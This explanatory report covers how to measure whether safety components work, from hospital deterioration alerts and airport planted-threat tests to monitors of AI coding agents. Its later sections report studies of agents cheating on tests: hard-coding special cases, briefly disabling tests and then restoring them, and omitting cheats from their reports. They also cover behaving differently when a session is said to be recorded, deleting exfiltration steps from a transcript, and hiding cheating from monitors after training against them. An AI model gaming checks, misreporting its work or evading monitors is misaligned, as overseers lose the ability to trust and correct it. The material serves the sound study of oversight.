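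A hospital can also run two versions of an alarm side by side and count how many patients each one flags before staff have acted, because the more sensitive version may give fewer early warnings, like detector A in the opening example. The same approach can compare rival products. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early-warning scores on ward stays at seven hospitals. Such a comparison can't show which product would save the most lives, since that depends on how staff respond to the alerts.

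### Randomised trials and staged introduction

An operator can measure S, the harm that a component prevents, by using the component in randomly chosen wards and comparing patient outcomes there with those in the other wards. Randomising by ward rather than by patient makes sense for alarms, because a nurse who gets an alert about one patient may also watch the others more closely.

A trial of this kind tested CONCERN, software that predicts deterioration from nurses' notes. It covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The comparison units ran the software silently, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units that received the warnings and 0.95% in the comparison units, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

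CONCERN looks for signs in the notes that a nurse has already recognised a change and is worried about it. An analyst checking for inputs that exist only because somebody has noticed the danger would therefore have been suspicious of this design. But a nurse's worry does not always reach the rest of the team, and the alert may help by passing it on. Checking the inputs is a good way to find possible problems with a component, but a trial is needed to show whether its alerts help patients.

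An operator that plans to install a component at every site can still measure its effect fairly by introducing it in stages, with sites starting in random order, and comparing the sites that have it with those still waiting. Suppose mortality among high-risk patients falls from 20% to 16% at the first sites, and from 20% to 18% at the waiting sites over the same months. A before-and-after comparison at the first sites would attribute the full four-point fall to the component, but about two points of it would have happened anyway.

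### Fewer deaths at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses Epic's Deterioration Index to estimate every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to decline seriously. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the system automatically notifies a rapid response team of critical-care staff, who go to the bedside. A study published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 measured deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system.

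The system sends no notification if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). This directs the team towards patients nobody is attending to, but it could also hide a new decline within those six hours.

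The study's before-and-after design can't establish that the notifications drove the fall in mortality, although Pennic writes that it "proved" this. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so the later patients seem to have been somewhat less ill. They may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and other improvements in care over the same period could have contributed to the fall.

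The group of patients counted as high-risk can also change. Suppose 1,000 patients cross the alert threshold in a year and 231 of them die. The next year, nurses record vital signs more often, which brings another 300 milder cases above the threshold, and 11 of them die. Mortality among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though nobody has been saved. Risk adjustment would correct for some of this, but probably not all. In-hospital mortality also leaves out people who die soon after discharge, so moving more dying patients to hospices would lower it.

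The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the records and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, says the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that copied only the software might not get the same result.

Rapid response teams visited high-risk patients in 37.5% of stays after the change, up from 25.3%. The notifications probably changed what staff did, but the extra visits could have gone to patients who would have recovered anyway. The evidence on deaths is much more valuable than a count of alerts or visits. It makes a benefit plausible, but how much the software itself contributed is unknown.

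### Comparisons without randomisation

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a study of the same Epic index with a design closer to a trial. It compares patients just above the alert threshold, who trigger an alert, with patients just below it, who do not. The two groups are almost equally ill, so if outcomes change sharply at the threshold, the alert is the most likely reason. Hospitals do not have to withhold alerts from patients they would normally flag, but the method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold.

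Another option is to generate alerts for a comparison group without sending them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards that did this. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the groups could have affected the result.

Grouping patients by how staff responded is much less reliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. The study classed patients as AI-guided if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, and as receiving usual care if staff did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the AI-guided group and 2.07% of the usual-care group.

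A patient whose heart stops before anyone has answered the alert can be counted in the usual-care group, which makes answering alerts look more effective than it is. The percentages imply about 31 arrests with usual care and 15 in the guided group. If eight of the 31 happened before staff had time to answer, counting them in the guided group instead would erase the difference. Staff may also have ignored alerts about patients they could do little for. The study adjusted for differences between patients, but that adjustment can't show what staff would have done with more time.

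### Planted cases

Outcome studies take months and need many patients, whereas planted cases can produce a result within days. In airport baggage screening, software inserts fake weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. The screener has to flag the bag and then learns that the threat was fake. Real threats are so rare that without planted ones an airport would have little idea how many its screeners miss.

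If an AI component marks suspicious bags for screeners, planted threat images can test both the component and the screeners. Suppose an airport plants 200 images and the AI marks 170 of them. Screeners catch 160 of the marked threats but only 6 of the 30 unmarked ones. The overall detection rate is 83%, but the screeners' rate drops from 94% for threats the AI marks to 20% for those it misses.

Screeners may have stopped searching bags that the AI passes, or the 30 unmarked threats may be hard for anyone to see. The airport can find out by hiding the AI's mark on a random selection of the planted threats the AI caught. If screeners now catch far fewer of these than they did before the airport installed the AI, they are relying on it too heavily.

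The method has limits. Planted cases resemble dangers somebody has already thought of, and a model might learn to recognise the way software inserts them. People also tend to miss more of what they seldom see, so planted images may keep screeners alert. If so, the measured detection rate holds only while the planting continues. The operator must also withdraw each case before anyone acts on it. A planted weapon takes up a few seconds of a screener's time, but a planted emergency on a ward could draw a nurse away from a real one.

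Developers can use known cases to check the software that monitors AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its monitor for cheating on examples identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

Many operators rely on a person to catch the component's mistakes. But research summarised by Kasneci and Kasneci found that people often accept incorrect AI recommendations, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably make them more careful. They call a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves "calibration debt". Every satisfactory result builds trust, while serious failures may be too rare to reduce it.

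A high approval rate can mean either that the component is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose a component produces 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 20 at random to appear careful and catches, on average, fewer than one of the wrong ones. Both have an approval rate of 98%. Planting wrong recommendations among the real ones would quickly show which reviewer is checking.

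Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and clear authority to override the system. They also want reviewers to justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. The proposals are reasonable, but the paper does not test whether they work together in practice. Authority alone is not enough, since the Waymo worker who wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals had the authority to keep the car stopped.

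### A record the agent cannot edit

Coding agents often supply the evidence that reviewers use to judge them, including the log of their actions and the claim that the tests pass. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) checked agents against a record they could not change. Each agent worked in an isolated container, while software outside the container logged every action with a cryptographic signature that would reveal any later alteration. After the agent finished, the host computer copied the agent's files and ran the tests itself.

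The agents were Claude models working on impossible puzzles from ImpossibleBench, where any pass counts as cheating. All their unprompted cheats were special cases written into the program to satisfy the faulty test. Ghosh compared several detectors on 55 of these cheats and 202 honest runs.

| Detector | Cheats caught (of 55) | Honest runs flagged (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with the full record | 55 | 5 |
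| AI judge with only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |
| AI judge with the report and a list of changed files | 55 | 4 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 | 5 |
| Keyword search of the full record | 13 | 10 |

The fixed rules checked for signs such as edited tests, test values copied into the program and attempts to use the network. They missed special-case code that looked general, such as code that returned zero whenever every input was zero. An AI judge could identify the purpose of such code.

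The judge did just as well with only the final report because the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 runs where Ghosh asked them to report what they had changed and why. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs. Asking for a report is therefore an easy and useful check, though it would fail with an agent that had learned to lie in its reports.

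The signed record was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, the agent disabled the failing part of the test, ran the tests and then restored it, so the final files looked untouched. In a scripted demonstration, an agent sent out a secret password and then deleted those actions from its transcript. A simple keyword judge reading the transcript found nothing wrong, but the signed record still contained the actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity in 40 runs and never altered its transcript, so the risk remains hypothetical for that model.

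The judge flagged about 2.5% of honest runs, so if cheating is rare, false alerts could outnumber correct ones, as with agents' reports of broken tasks. In Ghosh's study, the flagged honest runs contained something unusual, such as an attempt to download software or code adjusted to fit a faulty test, so a person could have dismissed the alerts fairly quickly.

The judge caught all 55 cheats, but its true miss rate could still be about 5%. It came from the same model family as the agents, and all the tasks were short puzzles with one kind of cheat. Ghosh also wrote 140 scripted cheats, some of them heavily disguised, and the judge caught them all. However, the judge read a record the agents could not alter. An agent that can edit its own log could hide its cheating from the judge.

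Monitoring also changes the behaviour it measures. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only 6 when the sentence "This session is recorded." was added to its instructions. A plain instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced this to one, so Ghosh doubts that fear of a particular detector explains the effect. A company that adds such a notice only during an audit will underestimate how often its agents cheat the rest of the time.

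### Subtler cheating

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much weaker results on a wider range of cheats. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 long conversations between a user and a coding agent, including 249 in which the agent does not cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the cheating subtle and realistic, and three software engineers checked them.

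The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it examined conversations one at a time and 63% when it compared several in a group. The second figure is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for cheating and honest conversations, although the paper describes it as the share of cheats found. On these 517 conversations, a detector that caught only 13% of the cheats and raised no false alarms would score about 45%, and a coin toss would score about 50%. These scores therefore don't show how many cheats a company would miss. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms when it examined conversations one at a time, but it missed most of the cheats.

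Different models or repeated runs agreed on a false alarm in only 3.5% of the honest conversations. A company that runs one detector once could see a higher rate, because this figure excludes conversations on which the detectors disagreed.

The detectors were good at spotting mechanical cheats, such as altered tests, but poor at spotting those that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They also tended to excuse a cheat if the user had accepted the result. AI reviewers can therefore defer too readily to people, much as people defer to AI. Detectors did better when most of the conversations in a group were honest, as is usual in real work.

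Several differences probably explain the gap between Truthgate's 55 out of 55 and these scores. TRACE covers 54 categories of cheating rather than one, its examples were selected for subtlety, and its detectors are almost a year older than Ghosh's. Buyers should ask which kinds of cheating a detector has been tested on before relying on its detection rate.

Held-out tests are an alternative to a judge. EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, compared the two on programming problems and found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, while held-out tests added little. That result may not apply to larger systems, where a held-out test can reveal that a database fails to combine two features even if the cause is an honest mistake by the agent that a judge checking for cheating might not flag.

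### When the detector becomes a target

A company that finds a good detector may want to train its agents to avoid being flagged. That training makes the detector's output part of the component metric, so an agent can improve its score by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better.

Suppose a run earns one point if it passes and the detector does not flag it, and loses one point if the detector flags it. The detector catches 90% of plain cheats and 20% of disguised ones. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise scores zero. The average rewards are then

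plain cheat: 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8

honest attempt: 0.4

disguised cheat: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Training will eliminate plain cheats but favour disguised ones over honest work. Flags could fall from 90 to 20 per hundred cheats, which would look like a great success on a chart. A penalty of more than two points would make honest work a better choice than disguised cheating, but if the agent finds a disguise that the detector catches only 5% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 11 points.

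Experiments support this concern. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Ghosh summarises, found that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. But after too much training against the monitor, the model learned to cheat without showing it in its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal in general.

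Developers can more safely use a detector's findings to repair the broken tests and loose permissions that made the cheating possible than to train the agent. They can also keep a second detector that plays no part in training. If the first detector's flags fall but the second's do not, the agent has probably learned to evade the first. The second detector stays useful only if nobody uses it to choose between models, since repeated selection is also a form of optimisation.

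### Indicators to track

Kasneci and Kasneci propose indicators for each of the hidden problems they describe. Several would help reveal a widening gap between how well a component scores and how well it serves its purpose, though each can mislead an operator who uses it alone.

| Indicator | What a change for the worse may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between performance on the proxy task and on the true task | Optimisation is improving only the proxy | The measure of the true task may be another weak proxy |
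| Rate at which people accept incorrect recommendations | Reviewers rely on the component too much | Auditors may not find all the incorrect ones |
| Share of planted review errors that reviewers detect | Review has become a formality | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Average review time per case | Reviewers are rushing | Experienced reviewers may simply be faster |
| Difference between benchmark results and live incident rates | The benchmark no longer resembles the work | Staff may not report incidents |
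| Share of seriously wrong outputs corrected before anyone acts on them | Later safeguards are weakening | Errors that nobody finds do not count |

For example, a hospital might audit 200 deteriorating patients each quarter and count how many its alarm flagged before staff had acted. If overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 84%, 87% and 89% over four quarters while early detections go from 60 to 62, 51 and 40, the decline in early detections began in the third quarter. The hospital could then check which update, threshold or quota changed in that quarter. It could also compare the audit with the patients' outcomes, since early detections would also fall if staff became quicker at recognising illness.

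Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend deciding in advance which results will lead an organisation to stop or reverse a deployment. This makes it harder to explain away bad results from a popular system. Their paper is a perspective piece, however, so it offers no evidence that organisations using these indicators find failures sooner. It also gives no thresholds that would suit every workflow.

### What the law requires after release

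US rules for medical devices rely heavily on incident reports. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to tell the FDA. The same deadline generally applies to a malfunction that could contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers have to investigate complaints, and the FDA can order further surveillance of certain devices.

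These rules do not impose a general duty to measure how an AI device affects patients after clearance. The FDA may approve a plan for future updates that includes monitoring. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Some hospital software falls outside the device rules, particularly if it supports a doctor's decision and lets the doctor independently review the basis for its advice.

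The EU AI Act requires more active monitoring of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor its operation, assign competent people to oversee it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 73 generally gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most incident reporting for medical devices remains under the EU's medical device rules.

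The Act originally scheduled the high-risk requirements for August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to show whether a system still complies with the Act, including whether it meets the accuracy its provider declared. A provider could collect years of data on that accuracy without learning whether the system prevents harm. The Act also requires that human overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but it does not require anyone to test whether they catch planted errors. Incident reporting has a related weakness on both sides of the Atlantic, because someone must first connect the harm to the component. For example, if X-ray software ranks an untreated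 patient behind ten patients who already have chest drains, her doctors may blame the delay on a long queue.
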